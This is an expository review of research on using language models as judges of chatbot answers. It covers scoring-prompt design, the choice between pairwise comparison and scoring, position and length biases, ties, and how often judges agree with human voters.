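When a prompt describes each score, the evaluator has to choose an order and labels for the descriptions. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the order and labels matter. Their standard prompt described the scores from 1 to 5. They kept the descriptions the same but reversed the list, shuffled it, or replaced the numbers with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v.

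On 320 MT-Bench answers, these prompt changes altered between 20% and 28% of GPT-4o's scores. Across all five judges, the range was 18% to 52%. Some of the score differences may be random, and the team did not report a second run of the standard prompt to check.

Altering a score doesn't necessarily make it worse. The team had human ratings for two benchmarks. The table shows the rank correlation between each judge's scores and the human ratings on one of them, BiGGen Bench, which has 2,780 answers to a wide range of requests.

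| Judge | 1 to 5 | 5 to 1 | Shuffled | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.567 | 0.584 | 0.595 | 0.563 | 0.575 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.518 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.483 | 0.484 | 0.481 |
| Mistral Small | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.511 |

No change moved a correlation by more than about 0.03. Listing the best score first helped all five judges here, but only three of them on the other benchmark, FLASK. Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats such as a reversed list or letters. The gains are too small and inconsistent to support this as a general rule, though an evaluator with some human ratings could test it for a particular judge.

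Xu and colleagues found that the scores change partly because some judges favour a position in the list. They had judges score each answer ten times with the descriptions in different orders, so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge with no preference should then choose each of the five positions 20% of the time. On MT-Bench answers, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 26% of the time and the first 19%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 23% of the time and the last 18%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference.

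Five of the six judges had a stronger preference with nine described scores than with five, which is a reason to be cautious about describing all ten points of a one-to-ten scale. Telling the judges to ignore the order did almost nothing. Averaging over several orders worked better, and three random orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

The order can also affect which answer wins. Xu and colleagues compared the average score over ten orders with the average over ten runs in the usual order. The top answer among four chatbots changed on 15% to 29% of MT-Bench requests, depending on the judge, and on up to 41% of news summary tasks. Some of these changes probably break ties, because ten runs in the same order at temperature 0 give nearly identical whole numbers, while different orders can produce an average such as 4.3. Many of the changes on single requests could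 also cancel out in a chatbot's overall average.

### Reference answers with a score

Evaluators sometimes deliberately anchor the judge with a reference answer labelled "Score 5". The judge can compare other answers against it, but the label may also pull the judge's scores toward 5. To separate these possible effects, Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to write reference answers for each score from 1 to 4, alongside the benchmarks' existing score-5 answers.

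When the reference answer had a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give the answer being graded a score close to the reference's. A reference with a score of 5 didn't have this effect, and it gave the best or nearly the best agreement with people. With this reference and a majority vote over three runs, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings on BiGGen Bench was 0.605, compared with 0.567 for one run without a reference. The vote may account for part of the gain.

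Adding a full-mark reference answer to the prompt still changed 35% to 49% of scores, depending on the judge and benchmark, so evaluators can't compare scores from prompts with and without one. A reference also suits some chat requests better than others. For example, a note to a neighbour about a barking dog can be excellent without resembling the reference.

### Scored examples from other requests

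A scored example shows the judge an answer to a different request, with the score it received. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested scored examples on RewardBench 2, where each request has one good answer and three worse ones. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored all four from one to ten. Its judgment counted as correct only if the good answer scored higher than the other three, so a tie for first place was an error.

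| Example shown to the judge | Accuracy with one score per answer | Accuracy with the average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| A bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| An answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

Adding an example to the prompt improved the judge's accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, and the gain disappeared once the evaluator averaged eight scores. Lail and Markham suggest that the example helps the judge use the scale more consistently, as averaging does. Averaging also reduced the share of ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. A sentence telling the judge what to focus on, such as factual accuracy, helped more, raising the judge's accuracy to 74.7% with one score and 83.6% with eight. But the gain with one score came mostly from mathematics and safety tasks, which RewardBench 2 includes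 along with strict formatting tasks and ordinary chat.

GPT-5.4 itself, not a person, scored the example. If GPT-5.4 scores two points too low, the example's score will also be two points too low, so this method can't bring the judge's scores closer to the human scale.

Examples with human scores could do that. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared showing such examples to the judge with using them to rescale its scores afterwards. Rescaling was unreliable with fewer than about 40 rated items, while showing the judge the examples did better. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), a small test of compliance checks, five annotated examples raised agreement by 5 to 12 percentage points for three small judges. But for a fourth, agreement rose by 44 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another, with no overall gain.

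### How much description does a scale need?

Judges agree better with people when the prompt explains what to grade, but long or elaborate explanations add little. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed parts of the BiGGen Bench prompt and measured how well the judges' scores correlated with human scores.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
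| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

MT-Bench's instruction for open-ended requests is closest to the last row, although it lists some general qualities. The comparison probably overstates how much descriptions would help Arena-style grading. In BiGGen Bench, people rated answers on criteria written for each task, so a prompt without those criteria leaves out which quality people were rating. Arena voters don't follow written criteria, so there is no equivalent text to give the judge.

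Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing only the lowest and highest scores on a five-point scale worked about as well as describing all five. This suggests that an evaluator could describe only the two ends of a one-to-ten scale, but they did not test scales of other lengths.

More elaborate prompts can make a judge worse. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares a plain rubric that describes every score with more complicated methods. In one, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail. In another, the judge graded separate parts of the rubric and a program combined the results. A third used DSPy, a tool that automatically searches for a better prompt, guided by model-written examples. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from expert scores, as a share of the scale.

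| Task | Plain rubric | Rewritten rubric | Separate parts | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 13.4% | 13.1% | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 46.9% |
| Biology questions | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| DNA-ordering tasks | 3.8% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

Across five judges and four tasks, the plain rubric had the lowest or joint lowest error in 15 of 20 cases. The differences on essays and biology questions were often small. Some of the large errors look like a prompt failing outright rather than slightly worse grading. With DSPy, for example, four judges had the same 18.8% error on the DNA-ordering tasks.

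None of the RAND tasks is open-ended chat. Every method started from a rubric, so the results don't show how much having a rubric helps. They also measure distance from the experts' scores, not whether the judge ranks the answers correctly.

### When can an anchor change the ranking?

An anchor that lowers every score by the same amount doesn't change the order of chatbots. A pull towards a number is slightly different, because it moves distant scores further than close ones. If w is the strength of the pull, then

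new score = (1 − w) × original score + w × anchor

Suppose a judge would give chatbot A's note about the dog an 8 and chatbot B's a 7, and w is 0.25. If both prompts contain an earlier score of 4, the notes get 7 and 6.25. The gap shrinks from 1 point to 0.75, but A still scores higher. The 5 in MT-Bench's example of the output format has the same effect, since every chatbot's answers are graded with it in the prompt.

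The order can change if the anchors differ. If A's prompt contains a 3 and B's a 9, A gets 6.75 and B gets 7.5, so B wins. With this strength of pull, B outscores A whenever B's anchor is more than 3 points higher than A's. This could happen if an evaluator leaves old scores in the prompt and one chatbot did badly in an earlier round.

Grading several chatbots in one conversation can have the same effect. Suppose their answers deserve a 9, a 6 and a 6.5, and each score is pulled a quarter of the way towards the one before it. The second answer gets 6.75 and the third gets 6.56, so the second wrongly ranks above the third. If the chatbots always appear in the same order, grading more requests won't remove the error. Shuffling the order for each request would spread the error more evenly, and grading each answer in a fresh prompt would prevent it.

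Even when every chatbot is judged with the same anchors, the anchors can change the ranking if they affect some kinds of answer more than others. In the Infobip experiment, the anchored prompt lowered scores much more for factual questions than for code review. This doesn't change the ranking if every chatbot answers the same requests and loses the same amount on each, but it can if one chatbot gets more factual questions than another, or if the anchored prompt makes the judge mark down one chatbot's style more heavily. The experiment can't show how often the ranking changes, because GPT-5.2 wrote all 20 answers.

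## Is it better to compare two answers than to score each one?

For ordinary chat answers, LLM judges usually match people's choices more often when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. Much of the advantage comes from pairs that would otherwise get the same score. Comparison is less reliable when one answer has an appealing style but doesn't do what the user asked.

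A judge that compares answers doesn't need a stable idea of what an 8 means, so it matters less how harsh the judge is or which numbers it favors. It can also choose between two answers that would both get a 9. Its task is closer to that of an Arena voter, who sees two answers and picks one.

However, the verdict in a comparison can depend on which answer comes first, and verdicts on different pairs can contradict one another. Comparing every pair also takes far more judgments than scoring each answer.

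### The same judges with both formats

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had the same judges compare the answers in each pair and also score each answer on its own. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict. The pairs come from MT-Bench, the chat section of RewardBench, and LLMBar-Adversarial, where one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks better.

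| Judge | MT-Bench, scoring | MT-Bench, comparing | RewardBench chat, scoring | RewardBench chat, comparing | LLMBar, scoring | LLMBar, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 90.2% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 88.5% | 95.8% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 91.9% | 96.1% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.5% | 60.7% | 75.7% | 88.0% | 52.4% | 36.1% |

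Comparison did better than scoring on both sets of ordinary answers, but worse on the misleading ones. Ties probably explain much of GPT-4o's 17-point gap on MT-Bench. The team used the single score the judge wrote for each answer, and equal scores counted as a disagreement with any person who had a preference. On RewardBench, the team used probability-weighted means, which rarely tie, and the gap was under 4 points. The two sets contain different answers, so ties may not explain all of the difference between the gaps.

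The advantage of comparing may also depend on the judge. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Wang, Zhang and Choi on all of RewardBench, where GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when comparing answers and 88.0% when scoring them. Smaller models did better when scoring than when comparing.

A larger test with a newer judge shows the effect of ties more directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers to Arena requests. It scored each answer from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different numbers.

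| Format | Ties | Agreement when the judge chose a winner | Agreement with ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% |
| Comparing | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% |

In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave equal scores to answers whose reference labels differed. When it compared the same answers, it almost always chose a winner, and its accuracy was 78.5%, so it could detect many differences that its scores didn't show. The reference labels were scores supplied with the data, not Arena votes, so this test doesn't measure agreement with voters. The test also included 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad.

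Comparing answers worked less well than scoring them in a smaller test by Landesberg, in which the judge had to pick the best of four answers. On 40 requests, choosing by GPT-5's scores achieved 79.8% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while comparing all six pairs achieved 68.6% and used about twice as many tokens. GPT-4.1-mini also did worse with comparisons on 100 requests (12.3% against 26.2%). The GPT-5 result needs particular caution because GPT-5's scores had achieved only 21.0% in the main test of 5,000 requests.

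Outside chat, the gains from comparison range from small to very large. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on people's subjective ratings of news items. A scale built from comparisons put pairs of items in the right order up to 4.2 percentage points more often than direct scores from 1 to 7 did, though in one case it brought no gain.

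The largest gain comes from essay grading. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Shibata and Miyamura used Llama-3.1-8B to grade English learners' essays. Agreement with human grades, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large errors more, was 0.021 with direct scoring and 0.633 with comparisons. A small model may be able to pick the better of two essays even when it can't grade either accurately. But the comparisons had to be converted into grades to calculate kappa, and that conversion may account for part of the gain.

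### When a superficial difference decides the verdict

Comparing two answers side by side draws attention to their differences, even those that have little to do with the request. One instruction in LLMBar is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer lists many uses of AI, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, and the other describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. People preferred the vacuum cleaner answer, but GPT-3.5 chose the list because it was broader, although the instruction called for a single example.

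The judge may identify a fault in an answer and still wrongly choose that answer. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that accompanied wrong verdicts, and 64 correctly described the weakness of the chosen answer.

They therefore tried a combination called PrePair, in which the judge assesses each answer separately and then uses those assessments to compare the two answers. On the misleading answers, PrePair raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same as when it scored each answer separately, but on MT-Bench its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed on either set.

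Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested style more directly. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering. They told the rewriting model to leave the facts alone, including any errors. The judges were four open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On average, the rewritten answer became the winner about 35% of the time when judges compared the two answers directly, but only 9% of the time when they scored each answer from 1 to 7. The larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

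A low rate of changed verdicts doesn't prove that scoring is more accurate, because a judge that gave every answer a 7 would never change its verdict. People didn't vote on the rewritten answers, and some may also have preferred the new style.

In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues used 400 requests with formatting rules that a program can check, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs", so the right answer was clearer. When an answer that broke one or two rules also sounded more assertive, comparison became much less accurate, while the accuracy of scoring hardly changed. When both answers followed all the rules and differed only in style, the judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

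The same tendency to choose a winner therefore helps when one answer is slightly better and does harm when the answers are equally good. Scoring is safer for checking whether a chatbot followed precise instructions. Its advantage is less clear for predicting Arena votes, because style also influences voters.

Style could also distort a ranking. When the team made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, those chatbots rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons, while the ranking based on scores changed less.

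### When the two answers swap places

A judge may favour the first or second answer regardless of content. *CARE* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which swapping the two answers reversed up to 30% of verdicts. The problem can be much worse with a weak judge. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 compared three chatbots' answers to each request, two at a time. For over 96% of requests, changing the order changed at least one of its three preferences. GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent.

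Evaluators who run each comparison in both orders need a rule for verdicts that change with the order. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends declaring a tie or asking a person. This rule is simple but ignores how strongly the judge favoured each answer. Suppose a judge compares the two notes about the barking dog, and gives chatbot A's note a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The verdicts are A and then B, so the result is recorded as a tie, even though the average of 57.5% favours A.

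*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds up the judge's probabilities for each verdict ("A", "B" or "tie") over both orders of the answers and chooses the verdict with the highest total. With GPT-4o as the judge, the share of verdicts that matched the human-checked labels rose from 78.7% to 81.5%. The method needs access to the judge's probabilities.

### Preference cycles

Suppose chatbot C also writes the neighbour a blunt note that proposes a time to talk. A judge might prefer A to B because A is shorter, B to C because B is more polite, and C to A because C proposes a next step. Each verdict is reasonable, but together they form a cycle, so no ranking of the three notes fits them all. Separate scores can't produce a cycle, because numbers always have an order.

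Cycles and similar contradictions are more common when the answers are close in quality. Xu and colleagues measured them on requests from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each chatbot with a fixed opponent. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, contradictions affected 4.0% of requests when the three chatbots being compared were far apart in quality and 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the rate was 21% to 23% however close the chatbots were. Some contradictions remained even when the order of the answers didn't affect the verdicts, so answer order alone doesn't cause them.

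Ties can produce contradictions too. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers in groups of four and found at least one contradiction in 11.7% of groups. Most involved ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. Such a result can be reasonable, since two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Summing the probabilities over both orders, which breaks many of the ties, reduced the figure to 2.8%.

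### Choosing a fixed opponent

Many benchmarks compare each chatbot with the same opponent instead of comparing every pair. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes this procedure for Arena-Hard-Auto, where the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. With 20 chatbots, this takes 19 pairings instead of 190, but the ranking can depend on the choice of opponent.

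Suppose that over many requests chatbot A beats chatbot B, B beats chatbot C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. A chatbot's win rate against itself is 50%.

| Fixed opponent | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

Each chatbot comes first once. If the evaluator uses all three pairings, every chatbot wins half its battles, and the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal strengths.

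Real win rates are less contradictory than this. Xu and colleagues compared 20 chatbots and found no cycles in the overall win rates when they averaged over both orders of the answers. Smaller inconsistencies still changed the rankings. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half their battles against the other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68%. When each chatbot in turn served as the opponent, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank in all 20 rankings.

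An opponent can also be a poor choice if it is too strong or too weak. Suppose X is 70 Elo points stronger than Y, and each plays 500 battles. Against an opponent halfway between them, X should win about 275 and Y about 225, a gap of roughly three standard errors. If the opponent is 600 points stronger than X, X should win about 15 and Y about 10, a gap of only one standard error.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in a test of 22 opponents on Arena-Hard-v2.0. The best and worst chatbots made poor opponents, and the choice of opponent affected agreement with human rankings about as much as the choice of judge. The usual number of requests was also too small to reliably tell closely matched chatbots apart.

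Using several opponents reduces this dependence. Xu and colleagues propose adding a chatbot to a leaderboard by comparing it only with opponents near its estimated strength. For a leaderboard of 20, this takes 5 pairings instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with Arena's almost as well as those based on every pair.

### What a tie means

The Arena method described earlier counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, which pulls two chatbots' ratings together. That makes sense if the chatbots are equally good, but a tie may only mean that the request was easy. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong chatbot and a weak one will probably both answer "Paris".

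Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined about 160,000 battles from three Arena datasets, in which 30% to 40% of the votes were draws. They used earlier battles to predict each new result, including draws. Their predictions improved by a relative 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, when they stopped changing the ratings after a draw. With Bradley-Terry ratings on one dataset, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Removing the same number of battles at random didn't help.

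The team also had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 requests from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely for requests rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. Chatbots with similar ratings drew hardly more often than chatbots with very different ones. The difficulty ratings came from a model, and only the easiest requests stood out, so easy requests probably explain only some of the draws.

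Counting ties differently can greatly change the apparent gap between two chatbots. Suppose chatbots X and Y tie on 40% of requests, and X wins 70% of the rest. If ties count as half a win, X's win rate is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 62%, a lead of 85 Elo points. If ties are excluded, it is 70%, a lead of 147 points. The second figure leaves out the requests on which the choice of chatbot makes no difference to the user. Evaluators should therefore report the share of ties and count them the same way in the judge's votes and the human votes.

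Ignoring ties is riskier when they come from the judge's scores, because many of those ties can hide real differences, as GPT-5's ties did in Landesberg's test.

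## How often do judges and people prefer the same answer, and why do they differ?

Published agreement figures also differ in large part because they treat ties differently. On MT-Bench, LLM judges and people give the same verdict in about two-thirds of comparisons when ties count, and in about 85% when they don't. Two people agree with each other about as often, so even an excellent judge would disagree with many votes. The other causes of disagreement are systematic: judges and voters may weigh length, formatting and factual accuracy differently, and judges tend to favour their own answers.

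### How GPT-4 reached "over 80%"

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with two sets of human votes from 2023. One set came from the MT-Bench labelers, who compared six chatbots' answers. The other was a random sample of about 3,000 votes from the newly opened Chatbot Arena, cast from 2,114 IP addresses. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the team recorded a tie if its verdict changed with the order.

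The table shows how often two raters gave the same verdict. The MT-Bench figures are for the first question in each conversation, and those for the follow-up questions were similar.

| Raters compared | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Share of votes left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MT-Bench** | | | |
| GPT-4 (comparing) and a labeler | 66% | 85% | 64% |
| GPT-4 (scoring) and a labeler | 60% | 85% | 58% |
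| Two labelers | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| **Chatbot Arena** | | | |
| GPT-4 (comparing) and a voter | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-4 (scoring) and a voter | 60% | 85% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 (comparing) and a voter | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Early Claude (comparing) and a voter | 53% | 84% | 48% |

The agreement figure of over 80% excludes every vote on which either rater declared a tie, which removes 484 of the 1,343 votes for GPT-4's comparisons on MT-Bench. The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how all 1,343 votes split.

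| GPT-4 and the labeler | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same winner | 730 | 54% |
| Both declared a tie | 156 | 12% |
| One declared a tie and the other chose a winner | 328 | 24% |
| Chose opposite winners | 129 | 10% |

GPT-4 and the labelers agree on 54% + 12% = 66% of votes when ties are included. When both picked a winner, they agree on 730 / (730 + 129) = 85%. They rarely chose opposite winners. More often, one picked a winner and the other called a tie.

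The 85% figure helps estimate how often GPT-4 contradicts a person who has a clear preference, but it overstates how often GPT-4 will reach the same verdict as a person, because people sometimes declare ties.

Leaving out ties also makes good and bad judges look more alike. GPT-3.5 and the early version of Claude agreed with Arena voters about 10 percentage points less often than GPT-4 did when ties counted, but only 3 or 4 points less often when they didn't. These two judges changed their verdicts more often when the answers swapped places, and each change counted as a tie. A judge that picks a winner in only the easiest half of the battles can still have a high agreement rate when ties are left out.

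With ties excluded, GPT-4's single-answer scores on MT-Bench agreed with people as often as its pairwise comparisons did. With ties included, agreement was 6 percentage points lower for single-answer scoring, because two answers often got the same score. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same answer 97% of the time.

Agreement also depended on which chatbots were being compared. With ties excluded, it ranged from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to almost 100% for those far apart in quality. The six chatbots included GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, a model with no chat training, so many of the choices were easy. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time on this set would probably agree less often when comparing two strong chatbots from 2026.

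### Twenty-one newer judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the most recent large test on the same human votes. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. They also used JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs from areas such as mathematics and coding, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. The table shows seven of the judges.

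| Judge | MT-Bench, agreement without human ties | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% | 0.484 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 0.372 |

Across all 21 judges, agreement on MT-Bench ranged from 78.8% to 85.1%, and kappa from 0.376 to 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two measures to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts. But correcting 85% for a chance level of one third gives

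(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78,

which is far above 0.48.

Ties probably account for the rest. The percentages leave out comparisons that the person called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Suppose people declared a tie in 22% of comparisons and the judge never did. Agreement of 85% on the other 78% would then be 66% overall, and the kappa would be

(0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49.

About half of the drop from 85% to 0.49 would therefore come from including the ties, and the other half from subtracting chance.

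The same formula allows a rough comparison with 2023. GPT-4's 66% agreement with the labelers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49. The labelers agreed with one another 63% of the time on first questions and 67% on follow-ups, which corresponds to kappas of 0.44 and 0.51. Judges released up to three years later are in the same range, so they agree with people about as well as GPT-4 did and as people do with one another.

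Over the same period, judges became much better at recognising correct answers. Kappa on JudgeBench was 0.309 for GPT-4o, 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4, while kappa on MT-Bench barely changed (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. An evaluator who chose a judge by its agreement with MT-Bench voters could therefore pick one that often misses errors. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one with human preferences and one with correct answers.

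Random variation in the judges explains little of their disagreement with people. When Norman and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench comparisons at temperature 0, the judges' agreement with their own earlier verdicts averaged 0.94 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. But a consistent judge can still be biased. Qwen3-8B was the most consistent, at 0.992, and also the most influenced by the order of the answers. In its verdicts, the win rate of the answer shown first was 19 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

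The experiment turned off or limited the reasoning of models that normally think before answering, so it may underestimate some of these judges. The MT-Bench answers also came from 2023 chatbots, and judges may find it harder to choose between answers from current chatbots.

### The limit set by people

Suppose 70% of users would prefer chatbot A's short note about the barking dog, and 30% would prefer chatbot B's full page. Arena records one user's vote. A judge that picks A will match that vote 70% of the time, which is the best any judge can do without knowing anything about the voter.

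Two people agree even less often. Both prefer A 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both prefer B 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time. If every request divided users in this way and each chatbot won equally often, chance agreement would be 50%. Two people would then have a kappa of 0.16, and the best possible judge would have a kappa of 0.4, so a kappa that looks poor can be the highest possible.

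Real requests divide people to different degrees, but agreement between people still limits how well a judge can do. If a share p of people prefer one answer, then

agreement between two people = p² + (1 − p)²

best possible agreement for a judge = p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

The MT-Bench labelers agreed with one another 81% of the time without ties. That could happen in many ways, and two extreme cases set the bounds:

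- Every request divides people 89% to 11%. The best possible judge agrees with them 89% of the time.
- People are unanimous on 62% of requests and evenly divided on the other 38%. The best possible judge agrees with them on all of the first group and half of the second, or 81% of the time.

The highest agreement with people that a judge could reach on MT-Bench is therefore between 81% and 89%, and GPT-4 had already reached 85% in 2023. This range is approximate because leaving out ties removes different votes for GPT-4 than for pairs of labelers. It still helps explain why three years of better models have raised agreement so little.

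The same calculation isn't possible for Arena's ordinary text battles, because each gets only one vote. Arena voters probably disagree more than the labelers did, because each voter applies their own criteria. Arena adds that a tie can mean two good answers or two bad ones, and that in a long conversation a vote may depend on something several messages earlier.

LLM judges could still predict Arena votes more accurately. The reward model behind AutoEval scores each answer and predicts a vote from the difference between the two scores. According to Arena, it predicts human preferences 8% to 10% more accurately than Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 do. Like the LLM judges, it has no information about who is voting, so it must have learned something about voters' shared tastes that they miss. Arena says that LLM judges have the most trouble when both chatbots are strong and neither answer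 is better in every respect.

The reward model had an advantage because Arena trained it on millions of votes from the same site. It may have learned to predict which answers people like without learning which ones are accurate or useful. The result shows that some disagreement between judges and voters is predictable, but a judge that reproduced all of the voters' preferences would not necessarily assess quality better.

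### Length

A longer answer may contain more useful information, or it may just repeat itself. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges prefer answers padded with repetition. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it for 2 of the 23 answers (9%).

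Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers among their 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the correlation between difference in length and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They warn that they used only one comparison prompt and one measure of length bias, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

Another recent test had a very different result. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a preprint in which researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University changed how answers were presented to a judge and checked whether its choice changed. Changing the length of an answer reversed GPT-4o's choice in 36.6% of cases. Norman and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a judge and found a correlation of only 0.003.

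Both results can be right because they measure different things. The correlation measures whether longer answers win more often across a whole benchmark, so it will be close to zero if extra length helps answers to some requests and hurts answers to others. The second test measures how often a change in length affects an individual verdict, in either direction. The correlation matters more for ranking chatbots, since effects in opposite directions partly cancel out, while the reversals matter more for a single battle.

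Evaluators can correct a ranking for length by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − θj + β × x))

Here x is how much longer chatbot i's answer is than chatbot j's, and β is the advantage from each extra unit of length. Fitting the model estimates β and the chatbots' strengths together. The ranking then uses only the strengths, as if all answers were equally long.

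Suppose chatbot B beats chatbot A in 60% of battles, which corresponds to a total difference of 0.41. If B's answers are always one unit longer and β is 0.25, length accounts for 0.25 of the difference and strength for 0.16. If the answers were equally long, we would expect B to win 54% of the time.

The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval applies the same idea to an LLM judge's verdicts. It estimates how often the judge would have preferred each chatbot if its answers had been the same length as the opponent's.

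Correcting for length can remove too much. If B's answers are longer because they include a step that A leaves out, some of the advantage attributed to length comes from content. The model doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, because it uses only the number of words or tokens.

### Formatting

Headings, bold text and lists can make an answer look more thorough than it is. In the Microsoft and Yonsei experiment, rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed GPT-4o's choice in 39.4% of cases. The average reversal rate across five features of presentation was 28.6%. Some reversals may have been reasonable, since putting steps in a list can make an answer easier to use. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer judges may react differently.

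In its guidance on auditing LLM judges, Google recommends checking for biases such as a preference for longer answers and too much weight on grammar or formatting, according to the summary in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

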